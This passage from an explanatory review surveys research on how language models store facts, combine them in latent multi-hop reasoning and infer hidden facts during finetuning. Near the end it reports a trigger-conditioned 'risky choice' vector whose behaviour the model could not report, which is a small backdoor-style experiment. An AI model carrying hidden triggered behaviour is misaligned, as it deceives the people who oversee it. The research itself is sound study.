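To study how a map forms, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a much simpler network, similar to Node2Vec, a method that gives connected nodes similar embeddings. It has no weights except a table of embeddings V, and it scores each pair by their dot product. At each step, training changes the embeddings by

ΔV = ηGV, where G = (T − Q) + (T − Q)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, T contains the correct probabilities (equal for all neighbours of a node), and Q contains the network's current predictions.

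At first the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so each node is most similar to itself and Q is close to the identity matrix. G is then close to the negative of a Laplacian. It shrinks every eigenvector in the embeddings, but the leading ones most slowly. As the others disappear, different nodes' embeddings become more similar, which changes Q. Eventually G no longer affects the leading eigenvectors, so they remain.

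In the experiments, the embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, but the network used only two of them to represent a ring. The researchers have only a partial proof of this process. The proof also can't explain why deeper networks tend to form maps rather than tables, because the simplified network has no separate matrix for storing a table.

Deeper networks formed messier maps. In some, the nodes formed a zigzag, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain that in an ordinary map, each node's embedding is most similar to itself, so the network would wrongly predict that a node follows itself. The zigzag prevents that error. It usually disappeared when they added training examples in which each node did follow itself.

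Whether a network forms a map also depends on its training settings. One ring network with small random initial embeddings formed a map without any regularisation. When the initial embeddings were 50 times as large and the learning rate was low, the network stored only a table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made the storage more geometric again.

### Perfect memory without a map

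Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that distances between embeddings matched distances in the graph much less closely for the simplest graphs. They trained eight-layer transformers to name a node that follows a given one, on graphs of 60 nodes. All the networks memorised their graphs almost perfectly. The rank correlation between embedding distance and the number of steps between nodes was 0.63 for a small-world graph, in which most nodes connect to several nearby nodes and a few have long-range links, but only 0.04 for a line and for a ring. Training on eight-node walks instead of single steps gave similar results.

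The ring result is hard to interpret because the connections ran one way and the researchers counted distance in that direction. The node immediately behind another was therefore 59 steps away, and even a perfect circle of embeddings would have a correlation of zero. The line doesn't have this problem, because embeddings in the right order along a straight line would have a correlation of 1. The transformer had memorised a longer version of the railway without recording its shape in any way this test could detect.

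Reddy and colleagues blame symmetry, because if nodes are interchangeable, many different arrangements of the embeddings fit the data equally well. They acknowledge that a one-way line has no symmetries, but argue that the task itself makes its nodes interchangeable. They also tested a ring in which each node connects to its four nearest neighbours, and the correlation was still 0.56 despite the ring's 120 symmetries.

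Shared neighbours may be a better explanation. On a one-way line, no two nodes lead to the same node, so no shared answer draws their embeddings together. In the small-world graph, nearby nodes often lead to the same places. The researchers also tested two-way lines, which still showed much less geometry than small-world graphs. But on a two-way line, nodes two steps apart, such as B and D, share a neighbour, while adjacent nodes, such as B and C, do not. The embeddings could therefore form a zigzag, which a simple comparison of distances would mostly miss.

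The direction of the training connections also mattered in the large path-star graphs. Transformers that learned the connections only from root to leaf failed to find paths in either direction. Those that learned them only from leaf to root could sometimes trace a path back from a leaf, but couldn't produce it starting from the root. Transformers trained on some small graphs formed maps from one-way connections, so it isn't clear whether reversed examples help a model form the map or use it. Ordinary text often states a fact in only one direction, which may limit how far these results apply to language models.

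### New tokens in a frozen language model

In a pretrained model, it is hard to tell whether a conclusion is stored in the embeddings or in the other weights. *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by adding new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and training only their embeddings. Anything the models learned about the new tokens had to be stored in those embeddings.

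In one task, ten new items had a hidden order, and the models answered yes or no when asked whether one item was smaller than another. When training included only neighbouring pairs in the correct order, the answer was always yes, and Llama learned to give that answer instead of learning the order. It was right on 97% to 99% of questions about more distant pairs in the correct order, but it also said yes to almost everything else, so it was right only 1% of the time when the items were reversed.

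The researchers then added reversed pairs at every distance to the training data, with the answer "no". Llama's accuracy on pairs in the correct order was 61% for items two places apart and 90% for items nine places apart. This is weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because the training data included every test pair in reverse. The model only had to convert "Y is not smaller than X" into "X is smaller than Y". But flipping memorised answers shouldn't work better for distant items, so the embeddings probably encoded rough positions.

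The embeddings also formed a curve similar to that of Llama's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 99. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the model treats the new items much as it treats numbers. However, the curve was visible only when they averaged embeddings from ten training runs. The method worked less well for equality. When the models had to link several equality statements, their accuracy was close to chance.

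Singh found traces of order in the existing embeddings and activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The correlation between an item's position and its true rank was about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months, which form a cycle and so don't fit on a line. But ordinary text lists the months in order and directly compares numbers that are far apart. These arrangements may therefore reflect relationships stated in the training data, not ones inferred by the model.

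### Does a map count as a stored conclusion?

A map of the railway does count, because the network can read distances from it without chaining facts. The star is less straightforward, because a network trained only on connections encodes which arm a leaf is on, but nothing in that training requires it to use this information. It can name the first node only after further training teaches it to compare the leaf with the root's neighbours. But that further training can't teach it which arm an unseen leaf is on, so this information must come from the connections. The heatmaps of similar embeddings suggest the network had already stored it. A more direct test would be to edit one connection and check whether the answers that depend on it change.

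A map can give similar embeddings to nodes that are close but not connected, whereas a table can record exactly which nodes are connected. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that this could make a network invent connections. Facts stored in a map could also be harder to edit or remove, because changing one embedding affects that node's relations to many others.

### The cost of storing every answer

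A railway map is compact because one position per town determines all the distances. Most facts about people and places have no such pattern. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in which each of N subjects has one randomly assigned answer for each of R relations, such as birthplace or occupation.

They prove that a one-layer transformer can store these facts in embeddings whose size grows only in proportion to R log N. Each subject's embedding contains all R of its answers, and a small module elsewhere in the network selects the one that answers the question. Training produced similar solutions. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, embeddings of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall, whereas a network with frozen random embeddings needed 512.

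The researchers then tested whether the facts were in the embeddings. They froze a trained network, invented new random facts and calculated embeddings that should encode them. The network recalled many of the new facts without retraining. When the researchers made the embeddings too small, 78% to 84% of the mistakes were answers to a different question about the right subject, as if a model asked for someone's occupation had named their birthplace.

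Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in pretrained language models. Simple probes on activations from the middle and later layers identified the right answer for 53% to 55% of facts in a benchmark based on Wikipedia, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The researchers did not test whether these models use the information.

The training data stated all of these facts directly. Storing their consequences takes much more space. To answer questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" from the embedding alone, a network would have to store an answer for every sequence of relations. With 16 relations, each subject would need 16 answers for one-step questions, 256 for two-step and 4,096 for three-step.

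Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network can't avoid this growth for random facts unless it stores more in its other weights. It could keep a large table of facts in those weights and look up one fact at each layer, which is on-demand inference. If it writes out the intermediate answers, it needs only the one-step facts, because each answer retrieves the embedding needed for the next step.

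## Do language models work out consequences when they learn a fact or when they are asked?

Suppose a language model learns from finetuning that John Doe, an invented person, lives in Tokyo. It has already learned that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. Someone then asks what language people speak in John Doe's city, and the model answers "Japanese" without writing anything else first. It must have combined the two facts either when it learned where John Doe lives or when it was asked the question.

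If the model combined the two facts while learning, the weight changes that linked John Doe to Tokyo also linked him to Japanese. The model can then answer with a single lookup of this stored consequence. With on-demand inference, finetuning links John Doe only to Tokyo. When the question arrives, earlier layers have to get from John Doe to Tokyo, and later layers from Tokyo to Japanese. Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning. Tokyo is the bridge between the two facts, and the question never mentions it.

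Models don't store every consequence of what they learn. In 2023 Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", even though this follows in one step and needs no second fact. A likely reason is that training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" rewards the model for producing "Tokyo" after "John Doe", but never for producing "John Doe" after a question about Tokyo. Working out the consequence when asked doesn't help either if the model can only follow the stored link in one direction. In later path-star experiments, transformers that learned a graph's connections in only one direction also had trouble tracing paths. Results for two-hop questions have been more mixed.

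### Where the two facts meet

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model that has learned a person's city infers the language spoken there. They finetuned OLMo-7B, an open language model with 32 layers, on sentences that placed 20 invented people in 20 real cities. They then asked which language was spoken in each person's city and ranked the 20 possible answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. The right language had an average rank of 0.00, compared with 9.5 for random guessing, although the finetuning sentences never mentioned languages.

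In a second experiment, the model had to use the new fact as the second step of an inference. It learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The correct name had an average rank of 1.80.

Feng and colleagues use the term extractive structures for the parts of a network that let it use a new fact in this way. They distinguish three groups of components, where a component is an attention head or one of the modules that transform the information at a single position:

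- Informative components store the new fact. If the researchers copy the finetuned weights of one such component into the original model, the right answer becomes more probable.
- Upstream components turn the question into something that can retrieve the fact. Disabling one of them does more damage when the later layers contain the new fact than when they don't.
- Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into an answer. They raise the probability of the right answer with their original weights, as long as they receive the input they would get in the finetuned model.

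The researchers estimated these effects for every component. In the language experiment, the informative components were mainly in the early and middle layers at the name "John Doe", and the downstream components were in the late layers at the last word of the question. In the mayor experiment, the early and middle layers at the landmark's name were upstream, and the late layers at the last word were informative. In both cases, the model seems to look up the first fact in earlier layers and the second in later ones. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two routes for retrieving finetuned facts, one at the tokens that name the entity and one at the last token before the answer. Some questions needed both routes, while for others either was enough.

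Feng and colleagues then tested this by freezing some layers, so that finetuning could store the new facts only in the others. The table gives the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop questions.

| Layers frozen during finetuning | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All 32 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

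The model recalled the new facts perfectly except when all the layers were frozen. But it could use a fact as the first step only if the fact was in the earlier layers, and as the second step only if it was in the later ones. We would expect this pattern if the model makes inferences on demand, because a transformer runs its layers in order. If the model learns only in its last layers that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it has no layers left in which to look up the language spoken there.

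Another possible explanation for the language experiment is that finetuning makes the model's representation of John Doe resemble that of a typical person from Tokyo, which already includes speaking Japanese. That would be closer to storing the consequence, although the late layers would still have to extract the language from the representation. The mayor experiment is harder to explain this way because the finetuning sentences didn't mention the temple. The model could have stored the consequence only if learning who runs Tokyo also changed how it responds to "Senso-ji".

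### Transplanting the second step

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model acquires machinery for using facts it hasn't learned yet when its training text contains a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose it has learned where someone lives, and a later training sentence gives the language people speak in that person's city. The model could memorise the new sentence separately, or it could learn to retrieve the city from its weights and work out the language. Whatever it learns the second way also works for people introduced later in training.

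This explanation predicts that facts have to come before their consequences in training. To test this, the researchers invented a new kind of consequence. They assigned an animal to each city, such as a tiger to Tokyo, and made up two verbs, one linking people to cities and the other linking those people to the cities' animals. OLMo-7B learned both kinds of sentence for 80 people. It then learned only the cities of 20 new people, and the researchers tested whether it could name the matching animals.

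The model did much better when it saw the first 80 people's cities before their animals, or saw the two mixed together, than when it saw all the animals first. It learned the training sentences in all three cases, so the order affected what else it learned from them. But the model that saw the animals first still generalised a little, which the explanation doesn't predict. Feng and colleagues conclude that some other, unknown mechanism also contributes.

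Their explanation also predicts that researchers could transplant the machinery into another copy of the model, and they tried this in four steps:

1. They trained one copy on the people's cities, and then on the people's animals.
2. They recorded how the second stage of this training changed each weight.
3. They trained another copy on the same people but shuffled their cities, and didn't teach it any animals.
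4. They added the recorded changes to the weights of this second copy.

If the recorded changes contain a general way of getting from a city to its animal, the second copy should name the animals that go with the shuffled cities. The average rank of these animals fell from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the researchers transplanted the changes from a model that had learned the animals without first learning the cities. This gave a rank of 8.38, so training on the animals alone wasn't enough. The main transplant also carried over some of the original pairings of people with animals (a rank of 3.30), which suggests that the first copy had partly memorised them.

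This experiment is better evidence for on-demand inference than the original question about John Doe. The second copy had never encountered the link between cities and animals when it learned where people lived, so it couldn't have worked out their animals then. The first copy couldn't have either, because it had learned different cities for the same people. The transplant put the two facts in one network for the first time, and no training followed, so the model must have combined them when it was asked.

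Feng and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B and found the same general pattern, but it was weaker than in OLMo-7B and depended more on the training settings. The settings also mattered for OLMo-7B. With a learning rate about three times as high, it still learned the facts but was noticeably worse at drawing consequences from them.

### When both facts are new

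In the experiments with languages and mayors, the model had already learned one of the two facts in its original training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made both facts new. They invented 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", trained models on them, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the sets, training also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so the models had plenty of practice at the task. They tested the models on the other 243 sets.

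Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer the two-hop questions immediately. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the loss and found that the correct answers were about as improbable as answers taken at random from other questions. So the models had not worked out the conclusions when they learned the facts, and they could not do so when asked to answer immediately.

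The order in which the models stored the facts probably doesn't fully explain their failure. If Hay's birthplace is in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies the spouse too late to retrieve the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in its middle layers, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Training the model to represent the bridge in its activations didn't help either.

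Models could combine the facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They also often succeeded when only one fact was new, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

When the two facts shared a document, the model may have succeeded by chaining them, or by linking Russ directly to Showing because the names appeared close together. The same shortcut can make a model seem better at two-hop questions about real people than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

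### Adding more steps

If models had stored all the consequences of the facts they learned, the number of steps in a question would make little difference, because they could look up every answer directly. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImplicitHop* with chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. A typical two-hop question is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They left out any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, and tested each model only on chains for which it had learned every separate fact.

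With written reasoning switched off, three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions from memory. From four hops onwards, none of them answered more than 12%.

This decline shows that the models had not stored every consequence, but they could still have stored some. Storing answers takes far more space with each added step, so a model might have stored the answers to many two-hop questions and hardly any longer ones, which would produce the same decline. Success on two-hop questions therefore fits either account.

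The decline is also steeper than it would be if models had the same chance of failing at each join. A model that joins two facts correctly 64% of the time would make all three joins in a four-hop question about 26% of the time, if the joins were independent. Even the best of the three models succeeded less than half that often. One possible reason is that a network has a fixed number of layers and each lookup uses some of them.

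Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions whose answers are unlikely to appear in any text. One example is "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" He chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
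| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four hops. The figures for Gemini are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to write the start of its answers and count any response that contained reasoning as wrong, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. Still, the improvement over GPT-4 is large, so the limit on latent reasoning has risen as models have improved.

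Part of this performance came from adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens contain no relevant facts, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. They raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions, and raised Claude Opus 4's from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions. Extra computation should help much less if the answers were already stored, so these gains suggest that the models work out at least some answers when asked. Filler might also make single facts easier to retrieve, which would explain part of the gain.

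Greenblatt also asked for sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these right, compared with 60% of two-hop questions. The model can look up both facts in a sum at the same time, but in a two-hop question it needs the first result before it can look up the second.

### The same steps with the facts in the prompt

The three models did far better when Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt. They replaced all the names with invented ones, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 other chains that used the same relations. Every model answered all of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. The models can therefore follow two steps without writing them down, and their trouble with two-hop questions from memory comes from something about retrieving and joining facts from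 the weights.

But accuracy also fell with longer chains when the facts were in the prompt. Kimi, the best of the three models, correctly answered 81% of the four-hop questions, 58% of the five-hop and 29% of the six-hop. When the prompt gave the same facts with their real names, so that the models could also use their memory, accuracy on six-hop questions was between 36% and 71%.

How well models combine facts in the prompt also depends heavily on the task. Detkov and colleagues gave 15 models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The three large models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Unlike the list of connections, the Wikidata questions name the relation to follow at each step.

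Smaller models can fail at even simpler tasks. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on a trillion tokens or more, then gave them all the facts they needed in a prompt of about 100 tokens. The prompt included the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, which of the first three was born in the same year. The models then had to complete a sentence about the birth year of one of those others. Guessing at random among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

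Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly beat chance, scoring about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the models were almost perfect at repeating a birth year that the prompt stated directly, so the difficulty was in the extra step. None of them had further training after learning to predict text, which may partly explain why they did so much worse than the models in *ImplicitHop*. These failures show that ordinary training doesn't automatically teach a network of this size to take two steps at once. They aren't evidence about whether models store consequences of facts in their weights, because these facts were never in the weights.

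### Why a known fact may not work as a second step

In 2024 Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers on single facts and on a selection of two-hop combinations of those facts. The networks first memorised the combinations and much later began to answer new two-hop questions, a delayed generalisation called grokking. But they succeeded only when the entity linking the two facts had also linked facts in the training combinations. The researchers traced this limit to the order of the layers. A fact used in the second step must be available in the later layers, and training on the fact alone may store it only in the earlier ones.

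Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked more closely at what the later layers learn. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about invented entities and on 273,600 two-hop combinations. They excluded 5% of the facts from all the combinations, so the network saw these facts only on their own. It eventually learned to use them as the first step of a two-hop question, but never as the second.

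The network completed the first step by the fifth layer, where it had a representation of the bridge entity. When the researchers replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact, the network gave the right answer more often as training went on. It had therefore learned a common format for each entity, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions improved at about the same time.

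The problem was in the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, a step that a simple linear formula could reproduce almost completely. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge and have to look up another fact about it. They had learned to do this only for facts that were the second step in a training example.

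This suggests letting the lower layers handle both steps. Zhang and colleagues built a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice and so can use the same stored facts in both passes. It correctly answered 97% of questions when only the second fact was missing from the training combinations, and 84% when both facts were missing. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, these figures fell to 79% and 66%.

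The explanation doesn't fit every result from large models. When OLMo-7B learned who the mayor of Tokyo was, no training sentence used that fact as a second step, yet the model could use it to name the mayor of the temple's city. The small network would have failed at this. Perhaps OLMo's original training had included so many facts about cities that its late layers could look up a new one in the same way. That would also help explain why Balesni and colleagues' models failed when the bridge was an invented person who appeared only in the finetuning data.

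Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, also point out that most of the controlled experiments train a network only on the answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every token. They compared the two training methods on 1,000 invented entities, half of which never appeared in a two-hop training example. An ordinary transformer and a plain looped one answered at most 1.2% of the two-hop questions about that half, whichever way they were trained. The looped network may have needed more examples, since it was trained on only two two-hop sentences for each relevant fact, while Zhang and colleagues had used about seven.

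Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped networks, called Baton, that pass the bridge from the first loop to the second as a token embedding, the same form in which the network receives an entity in an ordinary sentence. When trained only on answers, two of the three versions got nearly all the questions right. One of these two failed completely when it was trained to predict every token. At the position where it needed to work out the bridge, it was trained to predict the next word of the question. When the researchers removed that training target, it learned to answer the questions, though its accuracy later declined.

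The other version avoided this conflict by using a separate stream of activations to work out the bridge. When trained on every token, its accuracy rose to an average of 78%, then fell to 49% by the end of training. It could still recall all the single facts and usually found the right bridge. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the decline came from the second step. The researchers don't know the cause. The networks were tiny and were trained on only one sentence format, so the same decline may not occur in language models. But the result shows that a network can become worse at combining facts without forgetting any of them.

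The way a model stores a fact may also matter in larger models. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences after finetuning, from inert facts, which a model can only recall. A fact was more likely to be active if a linear probe could read it from the model's activations before finetuning. This predicted generalisation better than how well the model recalled the fact. The inferences in this study were statistical guesses rather than strict consequences.

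### Writing down the intermediate step

Many of these failures disappear when models can write a chain of thought. Balesni and colleagues' models performed at chance when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. Once that intermediate fact is in the text, the model no longer has to fit both lookups into one pass through its layers.

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to combine facts that they reliably know. They tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates and the order of events. They counted a question only if the model answered consistently about each fact in several wordings and answered each part of the question correctly on its own. Among three models that knew the facts about equally well, Qwen3-8B got none of the questions that combined two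 facts wrong, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 12% wrong and DeepHermes-3 got 47% wrong. These figures are based on only 17 to 25 questions per model, and the models differ in more than their finetuning. On questions that combined six facts, every model failed at least two-thirds of the time.

Letting the models write out their reasoning cut the remaining failures by a factor of three to five. In the cases this fixed, the model had the facts in its weights and could use them one at a time, but it had no stored conclusion to retrieve.

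Yu and colleagues also found that practice helps models combine facts without writing out the steps. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that combined several facts, rewarding correct answers. The failure rate on questions with four facts fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the models' knowledge of the separate facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The models improved only slightly on questions with more facts than those in training, so they had not learned a method that works for any number of facts.

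## Can a model infer a hidden rule or fact from evidence scattered over many documents?

In a two-hop question, the training documents state both facts, and the model only has to join them. In other cases, no document states the needed fact, and the model has to infer it from many documents. For example, thousands of documents might each give the distance between "City 50337" and one other city. Together, the distances leave little doubt that City 50337 is Paris, though no document states this. Evans calls joining stated facts deductive out-of-context reasoning, and inferring an unstated fact inductive out-of-context reasoning. He suggests that part of the inductive reasoning may happen during training, as the model learns to compress the data.

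The answer to a two-hop question must be true if the two facts behind it are. Scattered evidence usually only makes a conclusion more probable. For example, a coin might land heads either 80% or 70% of the time, with both rates equally likely at first. Either rate can produce any sequence of flips, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. One flip is weak evidence, so a learner has to combine many.

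### Recovering a function from its values

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer a hidden rule or fact from evidence scattered over many documents. In one task, they finetuned GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, each with a random six-letter name. A typical training document was Python code that applied a function to one whole number between −99 and 98 and gave the result. No document defined a function. For eight of the functions, some documents also showed sums or compositions (applying one function to the result of another), and the researchers used the other eleven to test whether the model's skill at combining functions carried over.

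They then asked the model to define each function, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. A model might sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of what it had learned, so the baseline was how often it gave that definition when asked about other functions. For a model that always gives one of the 19 definitions, the baseline averages 1/19, or about 5%.

GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions. It could also work backwards from a result to the input, although the input had always come first in training. Treutlein and colleagues think it managed this despite the reversal curse because it could rely on what it had already learned about inverting functions. It did only 6% better than the baseline at composing functions and 20% better at adding and subtracting them.

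The failures are hard to explain. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often writing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It also did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. Yet in a separate experiment it learned to define x + 883, which can hardly be common in its original training data.

### Naming a city from distances

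In another task, the hidden facts were the identities of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each city had a code name and 5,045 training documents, which gave its distance or compass direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not answer by naming a close neighbour. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance.

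GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten finetuned copies. When asked to pick a typical local food from five options, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The food question takes an extra step because the model has to link the code name to the country before it can use information about that country's food.

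Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities because a model's existing preference for a better-known city can outweigh the evidence in the finetuning data. When the hidden city was Ankara, the finetuned models answered Istanbul, even if the data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. The two cities are about 350 km apart, and hundreds of distances with errors of this size would easily distinguish them.

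### Coins, and rules without a name

One task tested whether models can combine many documents, each recording a single coin flip. Even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% reliability. When asked directly, every model preferred the answer 80%, which was wrong for all the 70% coins. But models trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly, so they had evidently absorbed the difference between the coins. Researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models also exaggerated the biases. On the training questions, all of them put the chance of heads for an 80% coin above 90%.

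In these tasks, the model can associate what it learns with a code name. Another task had no code names, and each document showed three inputs and their outputs from one of two unnamed functions. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When they had to pick the two functions from a list of five, they beat the baseline but still did poorly, so a model can use a rule without being able to say what it is.

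The fifth task hid the values of variables that could each be 0 or 1. The documents revealed only whether the sum of several variables was odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

### When does the induction happen?

In principle, a model could memorise the documents and work out the city only when asked. To see whether this was likely, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions. It did no better than the baselines on the cities, coins and 0-or-1 variables, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. A model that can't find the answer with the evidence in its prompt is unlikely to find it by recalling the same kind of evidence from its weights in a single pass, so it is more likely that finetuning stored the answer.

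The strongest two-hop experiments showed the opposite, with models combining facts when asked. The food question probably involves both processes. The model would have already inferred and stored the identity of City 50337, and would look up what people eat there when asked.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and Llama 3 also succeeded at the task with 0-or-1 variables. Later studies of this kind of reasoning have used Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so specific failures, such as the one with x + 5, may be out of date. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Most of these tests require that skill, though it is different from induction during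 training.

### A single vector can be enough

Training can combine evidence from thousands of documents even though it processes only a few at a time. To explain this, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that finetuning often does little more than add one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. This vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has, and the rest of the network then behaves as if that concept had come up in the ordinary way.

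The researchers repeated the function and city tasks on Gemma 3 12B, along with a task in which the model learns to choose either risky or safe options. The training data for the risk task never label an option as risky, but the finetuned model can describe itself as a risk-taker. They finetuned the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the output of small trainable matrices to the output of those weights. These matrices could in principle add a different vector for every token.

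The researchers took a layer that had learned a task and compared the vectors that its LoRA matrices added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line, although their lengths could differ and some could point the opposite way. When the researchers added this direction to the original model as a fixed vector, it reproduced some of the effect, though less reliably than LoRA. Vectors they trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on the functions, cities and risk-choice tasks.

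"Constant" needs some qualification. In the risk task, the researchers added the vector at the last token before the answer, whatever the question was. For functions and cities, they added it only where the code name appeared. The finetuned model would then work in three steps:

1. The code name "City 50337" appears in the text.
2. The added vector moves the activations at that position towards a state that later layers treat like "Paris".
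3. The later layers use what they already know about Paris to answer.

The model only has to learn a new link from the name to the concept. This also suggests how the evidence could add up. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney fits every city on a large circle, so a training step on that document slightly strengthens the link to each of them. The next distance fits cities on a different circle. Over thousands of steps, only the links to cities near Paris keep getting stronger, and the model never has to process two documents together.

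### Evidence that complicates this account

The risk task provides the clearest support. Wang and colleagues checked which tokens the vector for safe choices would make more probable if the model's output stage read it directly. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet", which has no obvious link to caution. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a related 2025 study, also tries to recover a finetuned behaviour with a single vector, either extracted from LoRA or trained directly.

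For Tokyo, however, the top tokens were meaningless. If finetuning simply supplies the missing concept, the vector should also resemble the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name. It did not, and training on the same function with different random seeds produced vectors that had little in common. Apparently, several different vectors can trigger the same later computations. So nobody has yet identified the concept inside the vector for a city or a function, although these results don't refute the account.

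A fixed vector can also produce conditional behaviour. The researchers trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Although they added the vector to every prompt, it worked almost perfectly on new examples of that task. They have preliminary evidence that it changes attention so that the last token picks up the trigger when there is one. The model still couldn't report that it had a trigger, whether it was trained with the vector or with LoRA, so the experiment doesn't show whether some inferences need more than a vector.

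These results all come from one model and one finetuning method, and they depended heavily on the setup. When the researchers trained LoRA on all layers instead of one, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about functions or cities.

### Choosing a concept is still an inference

If this account is right, most of what the model appears to learn about City 50337 comes from its original training data. The finetuning documents only supply the information needed to identify the city, which is log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, for a model that has learned about 10,000 cities. The country, the language and the food were already in the weights, and a vector of a few thousand numbers couldn't have held all the model's information about Paris anyway.

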